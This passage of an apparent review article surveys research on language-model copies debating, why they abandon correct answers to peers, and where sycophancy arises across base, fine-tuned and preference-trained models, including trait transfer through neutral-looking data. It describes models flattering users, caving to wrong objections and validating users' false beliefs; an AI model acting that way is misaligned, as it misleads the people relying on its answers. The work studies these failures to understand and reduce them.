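Conformity is a poor explanation for that harm. Ministral's copies gave up right answers 70.0% of the time, but they adopted the most common peer answer only 26.5% of the time, far less often than Llama's or Qwen's copies did on the same problems. They also agreed with one another less after debate than after self-correction. A limit of 350 tokens per response probably contributed. Under the same limit on MMLU-Hard, 82.2% of Ministral's answers were unreadable because responses that discussed the peers' messages ran out of space. With a limit of 1,024 tokens there, adoption of the most common answer rose from 19.5% to 80.5%. The study kept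 the lower limit for GSM-Hard, so its most striking gap may partly reflect responses that never reached an answer.

A smaller oracle gap doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's gap was 5.7 points after debate and 9.3 after self-correction, yet self-correction was more accurate. At least one copy had the right answer on 64.5% of problems after debate, compared with 70.3% after self-correction. The gap can shrink when copies converge because some abandon right answers that the vote would have missed anyway.

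Copies often followed the majority even when they read only a few peers. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's copies adopted the most common answer 69.4% of the time after reading two peers and 73.4% after reading nine, even though the revision prompt warned that peers "may be wrong". The paper attributes such conformity to instruction training and human feedback, but it did not test that explanation on base models.

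### Reflection, peers' answers and peers' reasoning

Hao and colleagues split the changes more finely. Their five copies of GPT-4o reconsidered each disputed question under three conditions: alone, after seeing peers' answers, and after seeing peers' answers and reasoning. Each time, the copies started from their first answers. This produced 5,200 cases, one for each copy and question. The table sorts the cases by the least information that changed the copy's answer. A case counts in the two peer rows only if the copy switched to an answer that a peer had given.

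| What changed the answer | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Peers' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Peers' reasoning as well | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

In another 1,687 cases the answer never changed, and 143 fitted none of these patterns.

Reflection produced the most changes and the largest net gain, with 275 more corrections than new errors. Seeing peers' answers added a net gain of 54. The last row covers only copies that had not changed their answer after seeing peers' bare answers, and among these, peers' reasoning introduced slightly more errors than it corrected. Across all 5,200 cases, however, individual accuracy rose from 36.9% initially to 42.2% after reflection, 44.5% with peers' answers and 45.9% with their reasoning.

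Reading peers' reasoning improved individual answers, but it did not improve the group's majority vote any more than reflection did. Across all 4,900 questions, the vote was right 76.2% of the time on the first answers and 77.35% after either reflection or reading peers' reasoning, though reading peers' reasoning used 57% more tokens. Compared with reflection, it corrected 107 majority decisions and made another 107 wrong.

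The copies showed some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. After adjusting for how many peers supported a copy's first answer, Hao and colleagues found that copies that started wrong and had at least one correct peer switched to the right answer 33% of the time when they saw only their peers' answers. Copies that started right switched to a peer's wrong answer 24% of the time. The discussion was therefore slightly better than the fair game described by the martingale result.

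Among the copies that started wrong and kept their answer on reflection, 49.2% had no correct peer to learn from, and only 11.3% faced a correct majority.

A persuasive wrong argument could also overcome this ability. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues chose 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed likely to give way and showed it one peer with a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the bare answer 64.4% of the time. It adopted the answer 78.2% of the time when generic text that resembled reasoning but solved nothing came with it, and 87.0% of the time when the peer gave a plausible wrong argument about the question. The generic text made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to give way than the bare answer did, but the specific wrong argument increased adoption in all three models tested. The specific arguments were also longer, so their content may not account for the whole effect.

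Without the reflection control, it is hard to compare how often different models change their answers. On the same kind of questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers on reflection and Alibaba's Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. The rate also depends on the prompt's wording. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when just asked to answer again and 16.7% when explicitly asked to reconsider.

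### How much remains when nobody is speaking

When a copy changes its answer after seeing its peers' answers, the cause could be the peers, the text of the answers, or both. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) separated these effects in six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using seven sets of questions. After a model chose an option, the researchers inserted six lines asserting the wrong option it had ranked highest, then had it choose again. They varied only the supposed source of the lines.

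| Text before the second choice | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six assertions with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Six assertions from numbered persons | 57.4% |
| Six assertions from named, chatty peers | 66.8% |
| Six assertions from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the effect remained when the lines had no speaker, and attributing them to numbered persons reduced it. Apparent expertise strengthened it, as did other signs that the text was evidence. A wrong answer presented as a retrieved reference displaced 80.4% of right answers without being attributed to anyone. When the six lines named an option that did not exist, the models gave up only 15.2% of their right answers. Six unattributed correct assertions also fixed 63.1% of wrong answers.

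Repeating a line is therefore a poor way to simulate a majority. In a smaller test with two of the models, a single wrong line overturned 91.6% of right answers when it was unattributed and 51.3% when it came from a named speaker. With six lines, the rates were 74.7% when the same sentence was repeated and 62.7% when the lines came from six different speakers.

These percentages do not predict what happens in a real debate, where peers often disagree and each copy can work through the problem again. The assertions behind the table all backed the same wrong option, and the models were small and chose an option without writing out any reasoning. Hao and colleagues' copies abandoned 29.3% of stable answers after seeing peers' answers. The experiment suggests that some of those copies may have responded to seeing an answer in the text, whoever had given it, so 29.3% is better treated as an upper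 limit on conformity.

If two copies write 36 and the third switches to 36, the transcript looks the same whether the third responded to its peers or to the repeated number. The difference matters when someone tries to fix the problem, because removing the peers' names would not remove the number.

### When disagreement disappears, and when it grows

Disagreement can warn a developer that an answer needs checking, but that warning can disappear quickly, as it did in Shu's panel of seven different models. Shu tested an outside check that ran each piece of code on a fifth of the available tests and used the result to replace one model's vote. With seven voters, one replacement can change the decision only when the vote is 4–3. Before the debate, 8 of 2,037 possible replacements changed a decision. All eight changes were corrections, but they involved only two pieces of code. After one round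 of debate, no replacement changed a decision.

The loss of visible dissent had larger consequences. Before the debate, the majority was wrong about 24 pieces of code, and at least one model dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong about 22, and all 22 verdicts were unanimous. A developer who sent split votes to a human reviewer would have caught two thirds of the errors before the debate and none afterwards.

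A second look without peers produced most of the rise in unanimity, so hiding the peers would not have preserved disagreement as a warning. Peers did influence which way models changed their verdicts. After the first round, 96.3% of changed verdicts moved toward the displayed majority. When Shu replaced the real verdicts with random ones, 89.5% of changes still went toward the displayed majority.

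The results omit many of the hardest cases, because unreadable replies reduced the 600 pieces of code to 291, and the excluded pieces had divided the panel more often than those that remained. But a smaller test on mathematics gave a similar result. In one round, unanimity rose from 73.8% to 97.2%, and unanimous errors rose from one to seven.

Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, found the opposite in actual copies. Three copies of Qwen2.5-72B answered medical questions and then debated for one round. On 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the share on which no two copies agreed rose from 0.4% before the debate to 15.2% after it, and on 499 questions from a second set it rose from 5.6% to 14.2%. Accuracy changed by 0.4 points on the first set and not at all on the second.

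It is unclear whether the copies formed three different opinions on so many questions. A missing or unreadable answer could also leave a question without a majority, and a three-way split on one question in seven should normally lower accuracy. The effect was much smaller for Llama-3.3-70B, which ended without a majority on 2% of 100 questions. Still, debate does not produce unanimity in every setting. Shu's models had only two verdicts to choose from, while the medical questions offered between three and ten options, which left more room for disagreement.

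Wang and Yang were mainly concerned with the reasoning of copies that agreed, and used software to compare the steps in their explanations. On the licensing questions, explicit contradictions fell from 10.4% to 3.5% of matched steps, but the reasoning did not become more alike, as its average similarity slipped from 0.801 to 0.787. The fall in contradictions is uncertain because the comparison left out questions without a majority, and counting all of those as contradictory would turn the fall into a rise.

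### Keeping the corrections while removing the errors

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* tried a prompt that promised models a payoff for each correct answer and told them to maximise it. Switches from right to wrong answers did not fall significantly, and in many cases they increased.

A more demanding prompt made debates more orderly but showed no sign of improving accuracy. Wang and Yang required each copy to state a claim, support it with a named medical fact, and say whether it agreed or disagreed with a specific claim from a peer. They told copies to change their answers only if they met stronger support or found a factual error in their own reasoning. The share of licensing questions without a majority returned to 0.4%, and the copies' reasoning became more similar. Accuracy was 2.4 points lower than in ordinary debate on both sets with Qwen and 6.0 points lower with Llama, though none of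 these falls was statistically significant.

Another idea is to tell one agent to dissent, though this instruction gives it no knowledge that its peers lack. Yao and colleagues wrote eight prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently and readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony, and tried all 45 pairings on two copies of Qwen. Accuracy on common-sense questions ranged from 82.0%, with two peacemakers, to 83.9%, compared with 83.6% without special prompts. The best pairing answered about three more questions correctly out of roughly 1,200, which could be chance alone, since it was the best of 45 results.

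Protecting a minority answer after the debate is also risky, and checking answers beforehand is safer. Shu reports that in *Minority Sentinel*, a language model read the whole debate and could overturn the majority, but only 42.7% of its reversals were correct, compared with 81.2% for a cautious classifier trained for the task. In Shu's own data, a rule that let code tests overrule narrow votes made only correct changes when applied before debate. After debate, the rule never applied because no suitable narrow votes remained.

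Changing who reads what, or who decides, has shown more promise. When Yao and colleagues added a Qwen judge to choose between two Qwen copies, accuracy on common-sense questions rose from 83.6% to 86.7%. The disagreement collapse rate fell from 81.7% to 41.3%, partly because a judge has to choose rather than leave the disagreement open. With three copies, adding the judge raised accuracy by only half a point.

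Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, trained two small controllers and left the debating models' weights fixed. After each round, software measures how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are. One controller uses these measurements to choose which peers each agent reads next, and the other adjusts the randomness of each agent's replies. Both learn from a reward for a correct final answer, so their training depends on an outside check, although they aren't given the correct answer during a debate. Wu and colleagues report better performance with fewer tokens than existing debate methods across mathematics and question-answering tasks.

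Without such a check, it is hard to block harmful influence without also blocking helpful influence. Hao and colleagues could predict which copies were likely to adopt a peer's answer, but not whether the change would help. When they gave the 20% most likely to do so a prompt encouraging independence, changes from right to wrong answers fell by 1.4 percentage points and changes from wrong to right fell by 2.1. Accuracy changed by −0.8 points, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

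The researchers then used the answer key to select copies that had been right at first, had stayed right on reflection and were at high risk of abandoning their answers. Encouraging independence raised these copies' accuracy by 14.6 points. The same difficulty arises in the fence example, where a prompt strong enough to keep the first copy at 42 could also keep the other two at 36.

In Hao and colleagues' experiment, reading peers' answers led to both corrections and new errors. A developer with an answer key could train only on the corrections, while one who relied on the majority would keep some of the errors too. Even training only on corrections might teach a model to recognise better answers, or just to switch when peers disagree. None of the experiments can show which, because they didn't train the models. An experimenter would have to train a model on the corrections and then test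 it with peers who are wrong.

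## Where the readiness to agree comes from

Language models are usually thought to agree so readily because people reward them for it, but newer experiments suggest that this is only part of the cause. Developers train most chat models on human judgments of which of two responses is better, and people tend to like responses that match their own views. Du and colleagues suspected that such training had made the model copies in their debates "agreeable". However, base models, which have only learned to predict text, already follow claims in their prompt. Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations then adds a tendency to back down when someone objects, and preference learning strengthens or weakens that tendency, depending on the data.

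### What human preferences reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

The researchers tested whether human judgments encourage this, using 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and a statistical model used these features to predict which response people had preferred. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors. However, no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful responses.

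Optimising for these preferences had mixed effects. Sharma and colleagues picked the best of up to 32 responses using the preference model from Claude 2's training, which had learned partly from such judgments. This made the responses less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to slant its feedback toward what users liked. It was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had probably contributed.

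*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that people in three preference datasets preferred slightly more validating responses on average. However, ties were common, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

### When a small preference becomes a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human feedback increases agreement with a user's false belief. In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is the strength of training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Let p be the share of responses that agree with the false belief before training. Then

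change in that share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z.

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over agreeing responses, m₀ is the average over correcting responses, and Z is the average over all responses.

Suppose a user believes that the fence needs 36 bolts, and the model agrees 30% of the time. If agreement earns a reward of 1 and correction earns 0, training with β = 1 raises agreement to 54%. If the rewards are reversed, agreement falls to 14%. A model that initially agrees only 1% of the time reaches 2.7% under the first reward. Training on a fixed reward therefore amplifies a tendency that the model already has.

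With weak training, agreement rises if agreeing responses earn more on average than corrections. Strong training can reverse this effect, because e^(βr) gives great weight to rare responses with very high rewards. For example, if every correction earns 1, while 90% of agreeing responses earn 0 and the other 10% earn 5, agreement earns less on average. At β = 0.1, its share falls from 30% to 29%. At β = 1, its share rises to 71%, because the model has learned to produce the rare, highly rewarded kind of agreement.

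The reward is learned from people's choices between responses. Shapira and colleagues show that it favours agreement on average when the average log-odds of people choosing an agreeing response over a correcting one are positive. The reward can therefore favour correction on average even when people usually choose the agreeing response in most pairs. For example, if they choose it 55% of the time in nine pairs but only 5% of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds are negative.

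Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. For each of many questions that included a user's mistake, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. Selecting for reward can therefore increase sycophancy, but these reward models scored correction higher on most questions.

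### Base models that follow their peers

If human feedback were the main cause, base models should resist their peers better than the chat models built from them. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, tested this on the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen model families. They scripted the peers' messages so that three other models each argued for the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Within each family, they compared the base and instruction-tuned versions only on questions that both had answered correctly, with a probability above 80%, when no peers were present.

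The model saw the three peers' messages in a user's message, as its own earlier turns, or anonymously. Across four model families, this gave 12 comparisons between base and instruction-tuned models, and in 10 of them the base model gave way to the peers at least as often. In the other two, both with Mistral models, the base model still gave way on 58% and 96% of questions. When the wrong answers appeared as Qwen's own earlier turns, the base model gave way on 92.0% of questions and the instruction-tuned version on 37.9%.

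This is strong evidence that models can follow their peers without training on human approval. One plausible reason is that in ordinary text, a statement that three experts chose A is usually followed by the answer A, so a model that predicts text well learns to give that answer. This explanation fits Hu and Qu's finding that assertions without a speaker had much the same effect.

The comparison is weaker evidence that later training makes models more independent, because it matched the questions but not the models' confidence. A model that gives the right answer with 82% probability and one that gives it with 99% would both pass the 80% threshold, but the first needs much less pressure to change. Kumarappan and Mujoo also inferred answers from the model's internal state instead of counting written ones. They ended each prompt with "The correct answer is (" and checked whether the internal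 state was closer to its typical state for the right answer or for the wrong one. Without that ending, and with the measure recalibrated, the effect of four unanimous peers on Llama fell from 80% to 68%.

### One peer who gives the right answer

A single correct peer removed much of the pressure to conform. The table shows the percentage of 400 questions on which the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B conformed.

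| How the peers' messages appeared | Three wrong peers | Two wrong, one right with an argument | Two wrong, one right without an argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | 75.8 | 5.3 | 13.3 |
| As the model's own earlier turns | 97.8 | 24.5 | 34.8 |
| As the output of a software tool | 97.8 | 44.3 | 55.3 |

Replacing one wrong peer with one that answered correctly and gave an argument lowered the rate by 54 to 73 points. Most of that drop remained when the correct peer gave only its answer, so the answer contributed more to the drop than the argument did.

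The format of the transcript also mattered. With three wrong peers and one right one, Llama gave in on 12.8% of questions when the peers' messages appeared in the user's turn and on 60.3% when they appeared as its own earlier turns. In the user-turn format, only a unanimous group swayed the model on most questions. Developers who train a model on its own dialogues have to choose such a format, and their choice could affect how much conformity the transcripts contain.

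A single correct peer helped much less in Hao and colleagues' experiment, which used questions on which the copies had disagreed, whereas Kumarappan and Mujoo kept only questions that the model could answer confidently alone. A dissenter seems good at helping a model keep an answer it already has, but much worse at leading it to a new one.

### Finding where the peers take effect

Kumarappan and Mujoo also looked for where in the network the peers' messages displace the right answer. Llama-3.1-8B processes text in 32 successive layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers, the model's internal state. They ran each question twice, once alone and once with the peers' wrong answers. Using a technique called activation patching, they copied the internal state at one layer of the run without peers into the same layer of the run with peers, then let that run continue. If this restores the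 right answer, the peers' messages had already displaced it by that layer.

Copying the state at layers 10 to 12 had no effect, because information from the peers' messages could still enter at later layers and lead to a wrong answer. Copying it at layer 14 restored part of the lost probability of the right answer, and copying it at layer 18 or later restored about 97%. The loss therefore happens mainly between layers 14 and 18. It came through attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from elsewhere in the text. An instruction-tuned Mistral model showed the same pattern.

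The patching experiments used instruction-tuned models. For base models, the researchers compared only the layer at which the wrong answer first overtook the right one. In the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, this happened within two layers of where it did in the instruction-tuned version. This suggests that both versions use similar mechanisms, but does not show that the same parts cause the switch to the wrong answer.

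### Agreement at each stage of training

Comparing a base model with its finished version cannot show which training stage caused the difference. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, therefore tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released versions from each stage. They measured how often a model dropped a correct answer after a user's rebuttal, how often it agreed with a user's stated opinion, and how much its personal advice validated the user and avoided challenging them. The table gives the scores as percentages.

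| Measure | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference learning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sharing the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
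| Sycophancy in advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Sycophancy in advice rose by 27 to 35 points between the base model and the end of supervised fine-tuning. Preference learning raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. The largest jump in OLMo 3's opinion score came later, during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Most of the rise in SmolLM3's opinion score came during an extra stage before supervised fine-tuning.

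Despite these results, human preferences may still be part of the cause. Other language models, already trained on preferences, wrote much of the fine-tuning data. A new model could learn to agree readily by imitating them, before its own preference learning begins.

The pattern differs for correct answers, which base models dropped more often than the fine-tuned versions did. The base models may have been less confident in their answers, which a count of changed answers would not measure.

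### How hard the push, and how firm the answer

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate the influence of a claim from the firmness of the first answer. They used multiple-choice questions and read the probability of each option directly from the model. The gap is the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the answer someone suggests. The push is the amount by which the suggestion shrinks this gap:

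push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it.

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. In the fence example, suppose a base model gives 42 a probability of 60% and 36 a probability of 30%, while a chat model gives them 95% and 1%. The gaps are ln(60/30) = 0.7 and ln(95/1) = 4.6. A push of 2 toward 36 would change the base model's answer but not the chat model's, although both gave the suggestion the same weight. The chat model would also be harder to correct if its first answer were wrong.

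Across 13 model versions from five lineages, training after the base stage widened the typical gap between a model's first and second choices by a factor of about two to twenty. This wider gap explains much of why chat models change fewer answers when a wrong claim appears alongside the question.

Every base model already responded to such claims and weighed them by source, moving more for a professor than for an unreliable stranger. The researchers checked ten such comparisons between sources in base models and their finished versions on four sets of questions, and the direction of the difference matched in 196 of 200 cases. However, part of the effect did not depend on trust. Merely stating that an option was on the list had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement.

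Models behaved differently when the objection came after they had answered. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, while every later version dropped correct answers more often than its base model, even when both had started out equally firm. This tendency already appeared after supervised fine-tuning. When the user named a wrong alternative instead, the fine-tuned and finished models switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly. In several of them, firmly held answers were nearly as easy to overturn as weakly held ones. This looks like a habit of complying, because a model that weighed the claim against its own confidence should have kept more of its firm answers.

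### Do the studies conflict?

Much of the disagreement disappears when the kinds of agreement are separated. Base models already often follow a claim in the prompt, whether it comes from a user, a professor or a group of peers. Later training is mainly what makes models give up an answer when someone objects, and it also accounts for much of the validation they offer in personal advice. It also makes answers firmer, which can hide a model's susceptibility in one test without reducing it in another.

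Two studies appear to contradict each other on how base models respond to an objection. Yang and colleagues found that the models dropped 59–78% of their correct answers, whereas Yao, Parihar and colleagues found that they mostly kept them. Yao, Parihar and colleagues used a bare objection, while Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to justifications and citations, and so contained claims that a base model would tend to follow anyway. The answers also differed in form, since Yang and colleagues had the models write freely and another model judge the result.

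The effect of preference learning varies with the data. Yang and colleagues found that it made Tülu 3 less likely to drop a correct answer and OLMo 3 slightly more likely to do so. Yao, Parihar and colleagues saw the same contrast between Tülu 3 and an earlier OLMo model. This agreement across different tests suggests that the contrast is real, and that preference learning does not in general cause or cure sycophancy.

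A debate combines conditions that these studies test separately. Each copy has already given an answer, as in the tests with objections, and then reads arguments for particular alternatives. The results suggest that both the base model's tendency to follow claims and the chat model's tendency to comply could affect how the copy responds. None of these studies ran debates among copies at successive training stages, so they cannot show how much each tendency contributes.

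### What an agent represents when it gives way

An agent that adopts its peers' answer may have changed its view of the question or only its output. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for evidence inside the network, using questions with an unstated middle step. For example, to name the country where Picasso was born, a model might first recall the city, Málaga, and then Spain. If it switches to "Italy" because its peers say so, an experimenter can check whether Málaga still shows up in its internal state.

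The experiment ran as follows:

1. The agent answered a question alone, and the researchers continued only if it was right.
2. Three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, without mentioning the middle step.
3. A moderator asked the agent to answer again.
4. Just before the agent's second answer, the researchers translated its internal state into a ranking of words, using a tool called the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words the state at a given layer is disposing the model to produce.
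5. They checked how often the original middle step was among the top 100 words, and subtracted how often an unrelated place or institution of the same kind was.

A score of zero means that the original middle step appeared no more often than the unrelated one. Among agents that had given in, the score was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B, 0.24 for Gemma-4-E4B and 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B. In the first three models, many of these agents still represented the fact behind their original answer while stating a different answer.

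The agents could have recovered that fact from their own first answer, which was still in the transcript, so Ni and Zou replaced that answer with a note that the agent had submitted one and repeated the test. All four models then scored between 0.25 and 0.43, so the agents could work out the middle step from the question alone.

Hiding the first answer also changed how often agents gave way:

| Model | Gave way with first answer visible | Gave way with first answer hidden |
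|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% |

Qwen3.5-4B's apparent independence thus depended almost entirely on seeing its own earlier answers. Llama moved in the opposite direction, so showing agents their earlier answers does not reliably reduce conformity. Ni and Zou had not planned this comparison, and it covered only four models, but the change from 8% to 89% is too large to dismiss as noise.

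### Why a trace is not a belief

The trace shows that the network computed something relevant to the original answer, but not that the agent still considered that answer correct. A model may recall Málaga automatically whenever a question mentions Picasso's birthplace, much as a person can think of an answer and then reject it. The agents that had given way also represented an intermediate step toward their peers' answer, more strongly than agents that had only seen that answer mentioned. An observer who treated every represented fact as a belief would have to conclude that these agents believed the facts behind both answers.

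In a stronger test, Ni and Zou checked whether the trace could still influence the answer by artificially strengthening the original middle step inside agents that had given way. At the best setting, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated middle step. This suggests that the two Qwen models could still use the abandoned fact, but the intervention had no such effect in Gemma or Llama.

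The absence of a trace is even weaker evidence of what an agent believes. In another control, the researchers ordered agents to state a wrong answer whatever they believed, and the agents complied. The middle step then almost disappeared in three of the four models, although the order gave them no reason to change their minds. An agent told what to say may skip working out the answer.

Ni and Zou also let three copies of each model debate freely. Only Llama gave way often enough to analyse, in 29 cases, and those copies still represented their original middle step, with a score of 0.20. Using these traces to vote did not improve accuracy. After one round, votes based on the internal readings were right 69–79% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 71–81% for votes based on the stated answers. A hidden trace could therefore be a sign that a consensus is shallower than it looks,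 but it can't replace an outside check.

The difference between a changed view and a changed output matters for training because the transcript records only the output. Supervised fine-tuning on "Italy" would train the model to produce that word even while it represents Málaga. Repeated training might teach the model to ignore the fact when peers disagree, or might weaken its representation of the fact. Ni and Zou did not train their models, so their experiment cannot distinguish these two effects.

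### Habits that pass through neutral data

Removing every example of conformity from the training data may not stop a model from learning it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OLMo 3 abandoned correct answers to factual questions when a user objected. Preference learning raised the rate from 12% to 32%, although the data contained no clear examples of such behaviour. Only 4% of the data consisted of conversations with more than one exchange, and the preferred responses agreed with the user no more often than the rejected ones.

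The increase came mainly from which models wrote the responses. In about half the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred response and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected response. The large model was also 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give up a correct answer under pressure. Preference learning makes the student more like the large model and less like the small one, and the student seems to have picked up this tendency to give in along with the better writing.

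In mathematical terms, if one model writes all the preferred responses and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the choices for a response y is

ln(probability that the preferred writer produces y / probability that the rejected writer produces y).

Many small differences between the writers can add up in this reward, even if no single response looks sycophantic. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels to make the small model's responses the preferred ones, the student's rate fell to 0.6%. Training the student only to imitate the preferred responses produced less than half of the original increase, so the contrast between the writers mattered. Removing the pairs that seemed most responsible, up to 60,000 of roughly 260,000, barely helped.

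Across 15 pairs of writers, the ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the student's rate. But the more sycophantic writer was usually also the larger one, so the student might have learned a broader trait, such as following instructions more closely, rather than sycophancy itself. Several of the test's objections did include an instruction to correct the answer. Either way, data that looked harmless made the student more likely to abandon correct answers.

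The official preference data for Tülu 3, whose responses came from many models, slightly lowered its rate. When the researchers had Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B rewrite the responses to the same prompts, the rate more than doubled.

### What copies might pass on

OLMo and Qwen come from different developers, so a habit can pass through preference pairs between unrelated models. Between related models, habits may also spread through data that seems to have nothing to do with them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues prompted a teacher model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers sometimes acquired the trait, although the data never mentioned cats. The effect depended on the teacher and student having the same or closely matched base models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026)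 disputes the effect's scope, attributing it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adjusts a small set of added weights.

Copies of one model have the same origin, but that alone does not give them a new trait to pass on. If the preferred and rejected responses come from the same model with the same prompt and are labeled at random, the two probabilities in the formula are equal and the logarithm is zero. The probabilities differ once the copies have different prompts or the developer selects among their responses.

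Prompts are a simpler source of the readiness to agree. A developer might tell some copies of a model to seek harmony, then train the model on their dialogues with those instructions removed. If the trait passes on as the love of cats did, the trained model could become more agreeable even when the dialogues contain no obvious deference. Yao, Shang and colleagues used such a "peacemaker" prompt in debates but did not train a model on them.

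Selecting training responses could have a similar effect without special prompts. Samanta and colleagues label responses that agree with the majority as preferred and the others as rejected, so a copy that gives in to the majority supplies a preferred response. The preferred responses may therefore come more often from copies that gave in, even if the developer removes every phrase that shows it. They may also contain better reasoning, because majorities are often right. An outside check would reject copies that gave in to a wrong answer, but it would still accept those that followed a correct majority without thinking.

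The formula of Shapira and colleagues holds for any reward, whether people or copies decide it, so it also applies here. If responses that follow the peers get a higher average reward than responses that don't, weak training will make following more common. Blank and colleagues measured agreement with users, and Cloud and colleagues measured traits such as a favourite animal. Neither tested whether neutral-looking text from copies makes a model more likely to follow its peers. A direct test would train one model on dialogues from agreeable copies and another on dialogues from independent ones, with all visible signs of deference removed. It would then show both models the same wrong messages from peers.

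## Repeated training on a model's own answers, without discussion

Repeated training on its own answers can make a model stop giving correct answers it used to give, even if its copies never read one another's messages. In the simplest loop, the model imitates text it generated earlier. In another, the model answers each question several times, and the training rewards each answer that matches the majority answer. Neither loop involves peers or arguments, so the results are a baseline for judging what discussion adds.

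### How imitation loses a rare answer

Suppose a model gives a certain answer to a question 5% of the time, and a developer draws 20 answers and trains the next version on them. The chance that none of the 20 is the rare answer is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If that happens and the next version exactly reproduces the proportions in its training data, it will never give that answer, and neither will later versions trained the same way. After two such generations, the chance that the answer has disappeared is 52%.

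The answer's expected share stays at 5%. It survives the first generation in 64% of cases, where it makes up 7.8% of the sample on average, and 64% of 7.8% is 5%. Expected shares also stay constant across rounds of conversation in the counting model of debate. In this simple model of training, pure imitation therefore leaves average accuracy unchanged but reduces variety. The chance that two of the model's answers differ falls by a twentieth per generation on average, and halves in about 14 generations.

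According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026), such a loop ends with a single outcome if it contains no human data. Each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its initial share, so the 5% answer would have a 5% chance of becoming the only answer and a 95% chance of disappearing.

Larger samples slow the loss. With 100 draws, the chance of missing the answer in the first generation is only 0.6%. Low sampling temperatures speed up the loss. If a single token decides the answer, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them. If two answers have probabilities of 5% and 95%, the less likely one therefore drops to 0.3% before sampling begins. A real network also rarely gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, and training on other questions can make the answer more likely again, so these figures show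 a tendency and don't predict what a given model will do.

The loss of rare answers is one part of model collapse. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported language models that produced repeated phrases within ten generations of training on their own text. Xie and Hu list three sources of error: sampling, the limits of what the network can represent, and imperfections in the training procedure. Each generation keeps the previous one's errors and adds its own.

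### Keeping the original data

The most direct remedy is to keep the original human data and add synthetic data to it, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues proposed in 2024. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) summarises the theory, which predicts that errors stay bounded if the human data remain in the training set.

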